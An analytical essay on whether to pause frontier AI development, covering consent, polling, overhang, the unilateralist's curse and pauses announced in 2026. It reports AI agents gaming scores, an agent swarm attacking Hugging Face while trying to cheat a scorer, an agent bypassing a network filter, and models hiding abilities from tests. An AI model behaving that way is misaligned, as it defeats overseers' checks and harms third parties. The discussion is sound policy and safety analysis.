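Someone still has to set the standard of proof and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. In ordinary surgery, the patient decides. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which matters here because a company that launches a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused.

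Taken literally, a requirement of individual consent is impossible to meet, because eight billion people will not all agree on anything. The same requirement would forbid aircraft from flying over houses. It would also forbid a halt, since some people who are dying would refuse to give up a possible cure. Supporters of a halt can reply that imposing a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one. This answers only part of the objection, because a government that bans a technology also stops others from trying to remove the old danger.

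A more workable test is whether people could reasonably accept the risk as part of a fair arrangement. Residents tolerate aircraft overhead partly because the danger is tiny, they can fly too, and their government regulates the airlines. AI currently does badly on this test because the danger may be large, the companies' owners would receive much of the gain, and nothing guarantees that everyone would share in it. A plan to distribute the benefits would improve matters, but it wouldn't help if launching the AI killed everyone.

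The other objection concerns who decides. In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that such systems should exist, and that public debate covered only how to control them. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Vox that power had become so concentrated that people could not even collectively suggest that nobody pursue the technology. Elections and legislation could give the decision some of the authority it lacks. A legislature can bind people who voted against a law, and it can later repeal the law, but repeal could not undo an extinction.

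Even a democratic government represents only some of the people its decisions about AI would affect. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and neither Congress nor the US president has authority from the other 96% to risk their lives. People in poorer countries, who may have more to gain from AI, have not authorised Congress to withhold it from them either. Children and later generations have no vote in any country. An international agreement would come closer to legitimate consent, though many governments that signed it would not represent their own people well.

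### What polls show about a halt

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its prohibition, so public opinion is directly relevant to the debate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an earlier poll that offered voters several alternatives.

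| Poll and date (2026) | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults | How great is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |
| Data for Progress, September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
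| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| The same | The same | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

The gap between the 68% support for a pause and ban and the 21% support for a ban probably owes more to the alternatives offered than to the Hugging Face attack, which took place between the two polls and may explain some of it. Data for Progress asked voters to support or oppose a single package, so someone who wanted strict rules and no ban could not say so. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates oversight, offered that middle option, and most voters chose it. The alternative also affected answers when the institute asked about local data centres. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules,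 and 38% when it was one with safeguards.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Together with the AP-NORC result, this suggests that Americans favour something closer to Amodei's pacing than to a general halt.

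Superintelligence may be an exception. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Statements like this tend to attract agreement because they mention no drawbacks and many respondents find it easier to agree than to object. The margin is still large, and the answer resembles Compton's rule in requiring the builders to show first that the technology is safe.

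These majorities are good evidence that AI companies have no public mandate for their present speed, and that a legislator who voted to slow them down would have many voters' support. But the public has no better way than the experts to measure how likely extinction is, so the majorities are not evidence about that. The questions also left out what people might have to give up, so nobody knows how many of the 68% would still support the package if they expected it to delay a cancer treatment by ten years.

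The polls also give mixed support to Bostrom's view that older people should want superintelligence sooner. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over, as he might expect. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the share of voters who were more concerned than excited rose from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Either older people don't share his priorities or they don't expect AI to give them longer lives.

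Respondents to the CBS News poll also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The United States can do that while slowing its own development only if China slows down too.

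## What a pause would gain and what it could make worse

Even if China did slow down and every developer obeyed a pause, the pause would be worthwhile only if people used the time to make AI safer and the restart did not undo their work.

The first full debate about pausing AI development took place in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts their views into five positions.

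| Position | What would happen | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Frontier training stops for about six months | Little changes, then progress jumps |
| Surgical pause | Frontier training stops just before AI becomes dangerous | Nobody may know when that is |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier training stops until a regulator is ready | A deceptive system could fool the regulator |
| Total stop | Frontier training stops for as long as possible | Training gets cheaper until almost anyone can do it |
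| No pause | Development continues | Safety work may not keep up |

The open letter of March 2023 requested the simple pause. Many of the debaters had signed the letter, but none of them defended its proposal, partly because companies would probably spend more than six months preparing their next big training run anyway. David Manheim argued for a regulatory pause, which the Senate bill of 2026 also proposes. Nora Belrose made the fullest case against any pause, while Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might never end. Manheim later concluded that the two sides differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. Events since 2023 have tested some of those predictions.

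### What people could do with the time

During a pause, alignment researchers could study why current systems misbehave before anyone built stronger ones. Evaluators could design better tests and repeat them without rushing to finish before the next release.

A pause might also improve security. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect a period in which AI can attack important computer systems that defenders have not yet secured. A pause would give defenders time to catch up while the attackers' tools stayed roughly the same. It would help less against biological weapons, because some of them may remain too difficult to defend against however long people work on it.

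Governments also need time to write laws and staff agencies. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a long halt, think leaders would need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentration of power even if someone solved alignment quickly. Amodei wants more time for public debate because society "must have a say" in how people use AI. Six months would be too short for most of this.

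### How quickly safety research advances

A year or two matters only if safety researchers can make enough progress in that time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some of the research. They did the work during an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

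The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they picked a small open model that showed it. Five agents then spent up to two days reading earlier research, inventing training methods and trying them on the model in runs of about half an hour. A separate program scored the results on several public tests. The researchers hid one other test from the agents to catch methods that worked only on the tests the agents knew about.

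The best methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten failures, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%.

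This comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic also claims in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. But in the study, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the samples were too small to distinguish such drops from noise.

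A second experiment came closer to the most important problem: using today's AI to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If this result holds up, work that would have taken months might take days.

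But the agents need a score to improve. Anthropic, reporting on related research, says the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Many of the hardest problems, such as finding out whether a model is hiding a goal, have no reliable score. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, which makes each experiment slow. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, and half-hour training runs on a small model would not have revealed it. Chen and colleagues worry that these obstacles could make alignment improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

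Checking the agents' work is also difficult. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, says that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and that these often gave the researchers who read them a wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents' errors will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice, because training removes the errors reviewers do notice. A government might then end a pause because of a safety assessment that was confident but wrong.

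The evidence therefore supports a pause better than it supports relying on automation alone. If machines can propose fixes in hours but people need months to design tests and check the results, human time limits progress, and a pause would provide it. None of these experiments shows how much a year of such work would lower the chance of catastrophe. In Jones's model, a fall in that chance from 10% to 9.5% was enough to justify waiting a year, but nobody can yet convert a better score on a deception test into an estimate of how far the chance would fall.

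### Pausing now or later

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. Belrose (2023) made the same point in *AI pause will likely backfire*, using the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as her example. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on then, so they wrote theory, much of which she thought was useless or misleading. She noted that MIRI had admitted its research from those years failed.

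Others disagreed at the time. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with Manheim that a pause on large training runs could not wait. *Pause For Thought* adds that the few alignment researchers its author had asked still had as much work as they could handle with GPT-4.

Later events mostly support Amodei's and Belrose's views on what researchers would have learned from a pause in 2023. Researchers could have worked on sycophancy with the models they had, but they could not have watched hundreds of agents organise an attack. They also would not have had the agents that Chen and colleagues used.

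Scher and colleagues argue for an early stop on different grounds. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so waiting for the ideal moment risks stopping too late. They want development to stop before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer that could run it as well as every computer that could train a new one. Each year of delay also adds more chips that inspectors would have to find.

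The two arguments are compatible, and a small example with invented numbers shows how to weigh them. Suppose a pause starting now would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, while one starting next year would cut it to 7% because researchers would have better models to study. Let q be the chance that a dangerous system arrives unnoticed in the meantime, which would leave the risk at 10%. Waiting is better if

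10q + 7(1 − q) < 8,

or if q is below one in three. If the later pause would cut the risk only to 7.8%, q has to be below about 9%. People who favour waiting must therefore believe either that researchers would learn a great deal more from the next models or that the danger is still some way off.

Amodei no longer believes the danger is far off, so he and MIRI now agree it is time to act. They still disagree about whether to slow down or stop, and about how much time is needed. He speaks of an extra year or two, whereas Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

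### Pauses triggered by tests

Some people would pause only when tests show that a system has a dangerous ability. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for this approach in the 2023 debate. Evaluators might check, for instance, whether a model can break into computers or copy itself to other machines and keep running there. If the model's abilities exceeded an agreed level, the developer would have to stop increasing them until it could show that its safeguards were good enough.

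Waiting for evidence of danger before pausing would give researchers stronger models to study when the pause began, and nobody would have to give up anything until then. It would probably also have broader support, since many people who oppose a general halt would still agree that a company should not continue with a model that has just learned to spread by itself.

The objection to such a pause is that it starts only once a system dangerous enough to trigger it already exists, because the test takes place after much or all of the training. That system could escape, or someone could steal it. Training methods would also keep improving during the pause, which might let smaller models exceed the same limit.

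The tests may also fail, because a model that recognised a test might hide what it can do. A pause that depends on test results is only as reliable as the tests. Testing can also create danger, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

A government could set the trigger for a pause well below the dangerous level and run the tests repeatedly during training. That makes a late pause less likely, but the margin has to cover what the tests miss, and nobody knows how much they miss. A fixed limit on training operations avoids this problem because inspectors can apply it before a run starts, but it is cruder, since it also stops harmless large models. A government could use both, requiring approval for large runs and stopping a run of any size that fails a test.

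### Overhang

Belrose worries most that a pause could create an overhang and so cause a sudden jump in AI capability. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps, because people then have no time to notice problems and correct them.

During a pause on large training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run two years into the pause could match one that would have needed 3 × 3 = 9 times as many operations at the start. Chips would improve too. Belrose says that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 in two years. With both improvements, a developer could match a training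 run that would have required more than fifteen times the budget before the pause.

The jump could cancel the delay, though it would not take AI beyond the level it would have reached without a pause. Suppose a dangerous system would arrive in three years without a pause. If companies caught up completely after a two-year pause, it would still arrive in three years. Researchers would have had two years to study today's models, but only one year to study the models between today's and the dangerous one.

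It is far from certain that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from AI Impacts, looked for technologies that stood still while one of their main inputs improved and then leapt forward, and found none. A discussion under the essay includes two partial exceptions, land speed records and the US navy between the world wars, but neither closely resembles AI. The lack of examples is reassuring but weak evidence, because a car maker has to build new factories to use a better engine, while an AI company can start a larger training run as soon as it has the chips.

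The gain might also be less than ninefold. Researchers test new methods partly by using them in large runs, so methods would probably improve more slowly while those runs were illegal. If they improved at half the usual rate, the gain over two years would be threefold.

Governments could also lift the limit gradually. Suppose that after the pause they let effective computing power, which counts both better methods and more operations, double every three months. If methods kept improving threefold a year, developers would need about 16 months to close a ninefold gap. That is much safer than closing it in one step, but progress would still be about two and a half times as fast as the normal pace from better methods alone. Belrose objects to gradual restarts for this reason and doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

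Scher and colleagues would go further and ban research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could build more capable systems without exceeding the limit on computation. Under the Senate bill's limit of 10^25 operations, a run just below the limit could after two years produce a system that would have needed 9 × 10^25 operations at the start. A single discovery can bring a larger gain than an average year's progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A ban on research would slow these gains and reduce the overhang, but it would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

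Belrose correctly predicted that existing models would keep improving without larger training runs. She expected cheaper computing to let them try many ideas and check their work before answering, and OpenAI's "o-series" models have since gained much from this approach. But she also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disturbed it. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, progress could jump suddenly even without a pause.

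There may be less overhang now than there would be after a halt. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* disputes a case against pausing by a writer named Leicht, who counts today's small overhang among the reasons to leave development alone. A pause, on this argument, risks replacing a fairly good situation with a worse one. The argument gives too little weight to what people might learn during a pause, though it would be strong if a pause changed only the circumstances in which AI arrives.

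### Research and treatments forgone

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage safety research by confining it to old models. Engineers make cars and software safe by finding faults and fixing them, and she thought alignment would work the same way. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to GPT-4, which she thought was already about as well aligned as it could be.

This objection was stronger then than it is now. A pause today would leave researchers with models that deceive, cheat and cooperate against instructions, and nobody has explained or corrected all of that behaviour. In the August study, fixes for small models also carried over to larger ones, which suggests that some work on old models stays useful. But those models differed in size by a factor of only 4.7, while effective computing power might jump ninefold after a two-year pause. After a few years of a pause, researchers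 might well run out of useful experiments.

Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She argued that developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, so training would almost certainly remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not improve the system's score. But cheating can improve the score, so training may encourage it. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat a scoring system when they attacked Hugging Face.

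People would also wait longer for medicines and higher incomes. About 124 million people die every two years, by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. If AI would soon have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 12 million more deaths. Reducing the chance of human extinction by 0.15 percentage points would save as many people on average, even counting only those now alive. A tenth is probably too high, because treatments take a long time to test and distribute. Scher and colleagues would also keep existing AI in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, although they admit that their plan would sacrifice some benefits. The losses grow with each year of a pause, and are easiest to justify if the pause is short and achieves something.

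### Who would grant exemptions

If a pause allows useful AI, someone must decide what counts as useful. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, officials would approve and monitor every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and anything larger would be illegal. A council led by the United States and China would control the rules. These officials could favour certain companies or exempt their own armed forces. Even if the officials were honest, a pause could protect the companies that already sell the best models, because no newcomer could train a better one.

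Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that the greatest danger from AI is that it concentrates power, because a dictator or company could replace disobedient people with loyal machines. He opposed rules that would entrust AI to a few supposedly safer companies. Belrose feared that enforcing a worldwide pause would require a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny.

Manheim replied that no arms treaty had led to global tyranny. *Pause For Thought* agrees that world dictatorship is unlikely, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or having little effect. Scher and colleagues add that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They suggest limiting the officials' authority, making their decisions public and dividing control among several countries.

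Their comparison is convincing against an unregulated race, but less so against pacing with outside evaluators, which would need fewer new powers than a halt. Their plan also postpones part of the problem, because one of the conditions they suggest for ending the halt is a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI, and whoever ran it would eventually control a superintelligence too.

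### A pause that never ends

*Pause For Thought* cites Barnett's point that temporary bans often become permanent, as the halt to nuclear tests above ground did. Regulation can have the same effect when an agency becomes so strict that an industry almost stops building, which he thought had happened to American nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months, and they never restarted. But in 1974 biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them within a couple of years under safety rules.

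AI might follow the German example because it is hard to show that a system is safe. Passing a test proves little if a model could be hiding its intentions, and officials would face more blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a cure. Overhang adds to the difficulty because restarting becomes more frightening as the pause goes on.

Barnett's concern looks more realistic than it did in 2023, since the Future of Life Institute no longer limits the pause it calls for to six months. But this is only evidence of a change in campaigners' demands, because no government has yet imposed a pause and found itself unable to lift it. A very long pause would also become harder to maintain as training grew cheaper.

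Many supporters do not regard a long pause as a failure. The campaigner Holly Elmore wants a pause to last until alignment research succeeds or effective rules are in place, and she thinks the pause should keep people alive if alignment turns out to be impossible. *We're Not Ready* describes a less absolute version, in which developers would advance a little whenever the risk of doing so was negligible, then stop again. It says this could plausibly take decades.

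*Pause For Thought* expresses more worry about a world that never gets AI than about one that does. It puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but says a world without AI would more likely than not end or decline badly within a century, through engineered diseases or political and economic decay. Severe decline is much less bad than extinction, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. They help explain why its author would consider a short pause but still fear a permanent one.

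The rules for ending a pause could reduce this danger. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. Officials could measure progress towards this standard more easily than progress towards proof of safety, though they could still disagree about whether it had been met. A legislature could instead make the pause expire after two years unless it voted to renew it. Supporters of continued development would then no longer need a majority to restart it, but the pause might end before anyone knew how to build the next systems safely.

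## Whether one developer should stop if others continue

The case for a pause has so far assumed that every developer obeys it. A single company controls only its own training runs, and if it stops, its rivals may carry on. People who run AI companies often say that someone worse would then build the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

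1. The others will continue.
2. Our stopping will not slow them down.
3. Our presence at the front makes the outcome better.

The first two arguments would make a unilateral halt pointless, but only the third would make it a mistake. A company that can't defend the third has little reason besides profit to keep developing AI.

### Whether the others would continue, and how fast

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi reads an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. When OpenAI slowed some of its training that August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggested that Meta was doing the opposite.

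By September the premise that others would continue looked less certain. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's call for pacing. Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, though Siddiqui doubts that they would agree. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each continue because they expect the other four to, their own choices make that expectation correct.

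The second premise is weaker. Companies learn from one another: they see what is possible from a rival's working product, hire each other's researchers, and can train their own models on the leader's published answers. They also hurry when they fear falling behind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and released their own chatbot within months.

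Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and, by its own account, kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. This didn't prevent the race that ChatGPT set off, though it may have delayed the start by some months. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leading developer that stopped would therefore slow its rivals somewhat, at least until they hired its engineers and took over its customers.

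### Whether it helps to be at the front

Amodei defends the third premise with what he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that builds carefully shows that careful methods work, and others adopt them to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

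The best recent example of one developer following another is Anthropic's September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which OpenAI soon matched. But thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Companies evidently copy promises that require little sacrifice, but it is harder to show that they would copy one that requires a large sacrifice, such as giving up a year of progress.

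thezvi also objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. By building ever stronger models in order to set an example, it pushes others to build stronger models as well as to behave better, and he considers even its own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can set an example without being the leader, although he thinks it then has less influence. If so, the third premise may justify staying in the industry, but it doesn't justify being first.

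Continuing also sets an example. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), argues that if a company as worried as Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. This is another reason to stay, since a company that left might allow the leading rival to become dominant. The concern is serious when only two or three companies lead, but it is not a reason to develop AI quickly.

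The third premise also requires a company to judge its own virtue. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023, again promising a safer alternative. Each founder may have been sincere, and perhaps one of them was right. But the result was four companies racing instead of one, and they cannot all be the careful company that keeps the others in check.

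### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

If a company that stopped would immediately be replaced by another just as dangerous, would that excuse it for continuing? The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

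Glover argues that anyone who judges actions by their results must take seriously the excuse that others will continue anyway, when the results are the same either way. But they have to be the same in every respect, including the side effects. If one developer stops, its replacement may be less able or start later, and its refusal may encourage others to refuse.

Glover also warned against ignoring harms because they are small. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager. No single bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet all hundred villagers still go hungry. He concludes that even a tiny share of a harm counts. Similarly, an AI company that added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction would barely change any one person's prospects,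 but among eight billion people this amounts to eight million expected deaths.

Some people would refuse to take part whatever the results. Glover discusses the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. This gives an engineer a reason to resign even if the company would immediately hire a replacement. It is less helpful to someone who could make a dangerous system safer by staying, because resigning would spare that person involvement but leave others at greater risk.

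The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this decision. He joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British team there, told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and did so before the new year.

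In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat recalled that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the physics worked, some because they hoped the bomb would save lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He left alone, and because security officers suspected him of spying, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why. His departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the Americans tested in July 1945, because he was one replaceable physicist among many. His silence also meant that he could not set an example for the others.

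Rotblat nevertheless checked whether his reason for joining still held, which is rare in a race. The German army had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, so the Allies spent much of the war racing a rival that had largely dropped out. AI companies do have real competitors, but a company that continues only because of them should be able to say what evidence would make it stop. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out.

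Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned much more publicly in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Alberto credits his resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and Siddiqui lists departures and public warnings among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious tone. The Hugging Face attack happened only weeks before he resigned, so nobody can separate its influence from his. Still, a researcher who explains why he is leaving may have an effect beyond his own work, even if the company can replace him.

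### The unilateralist's curse

Having more companies increases the danger even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). Suppose several people want the same good outcome, each can take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether the action is safe. The action will happen if even one of them wrongly judges it safe.

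Suppose five developers could each launch a system that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to launch, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%. With ten developers it is about 65%. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that each actor give weight to what the others think instead of acting on its own judgement alone. If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five developers, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 0.9%.

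These figures depend on the errors being independent. Companies that use similar tests may all miss the same fault, and if their errors were identical, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote. Companies would then gain more from having different people check their systems than from voting.

By the same arithmetic, if one of the five developers stops, the chance of a mistaken launch falls from 41% to 34%, provided that investors don't fund a replacement. But the company might reduce the danger more by staying if its example made the others more careful. If its own chance of error is 10%, its presence would have to lower each rival's chance from 10% to below about 7.6% to make up for the danger it adds. If its own chance is 5%, a fall to below about 8.8% would be enough. Nobody has measured such an effect, so a company that relies on the third premise is guessing about its own influence.

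The curse can also work in reverse. If every developer had a veto, one overly pessimistic developer could block a safe and useful system. But a company that stops alone cannot block its rivals. If it stops by mistake, they will still build the system and the world loses little, whereas nobody else can undo a mistaken launch. A developer that is unsure whether to continue therefore has some reason to lean towards stopping.

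### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead of its rivals can pause development without falling behind, which people call "spending a lead". If its nearest rival would take six months to match its current model, the company can stop for almost six months and still be ahead.

Slowing down also uses up a company's lead if its rival continues at full speed. A company with a lead of L months that slows to a fraction s of its normal speed stays ahead for L/(1 − s) months. At half speed, a nine-month lead lasts eighteen months. The company makes nine months' progress in that time, so it has delayed its work by nine months, the same delay as if it had stopped completely until the rival caught up.

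If the leading company shut down permanently, the most advanced AI would stop improving only until the second company caught up. A company that is already behind would not cause this delay by leaving, though its exit would reduce competition and the number of possible mistaken launches.

The relevant lead depends on who stops. According to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are only a few months apart, and American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In late 2025 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by only about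 three months.

The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because many of the best open models are Chinese. Both are averages over past years, when Meta's open models were also competitive, so neither measures the gap today. Both also rely on tests of models that outsiders can use. A company may keep its strongest model to itself, which makes its lead longer than it looks, while a rival that trains for the tests can look closer than it is. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier itself.

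Amodei argues that coordinated pacing could provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's position. If all the American companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to another, and they could use their lead over China, which is longer than their leads over one another. But he wants an extra year or two, and the lead over China is only six to twelve months. The rest of the time would have to come from slowing China down or from China agreeing to slow itself. Amodei favours restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

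A company ahead of its rivals can use up its lead on a pause only once. Bostrom advises pausing when a dangerous system is ready, which would mean saving the lead until then. But if the company keeps waiting for a more dangerous moment, a rival may close the gap first, or the moment may pass unnoticed.

### What companies did in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule is more realistic about competition, but it constrains the company least when its rivals are closest, which is also when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

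Both leading companies did hold back work later that year.

| Announced (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; possible hacking ability of Astra |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | No end date given; on hold until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment | The same |
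| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not given | Safety and security work |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, not an incident |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, usually after pretraining, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. OpenAI used its two-week pause in August to secure its research environments, attack its own systems to find weaknesses, and monitor more of its models' activity, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Smaller training runs continued during the pause.

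The September pause was broader and followed an incident in which an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, late that month after its own researchers raised concerns. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

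Anthropic announced on 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's statement, that it had postponed the start of pretraining from November to January. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company has moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, is moving well over a hundred more, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects will continue and make up some of the lost time.

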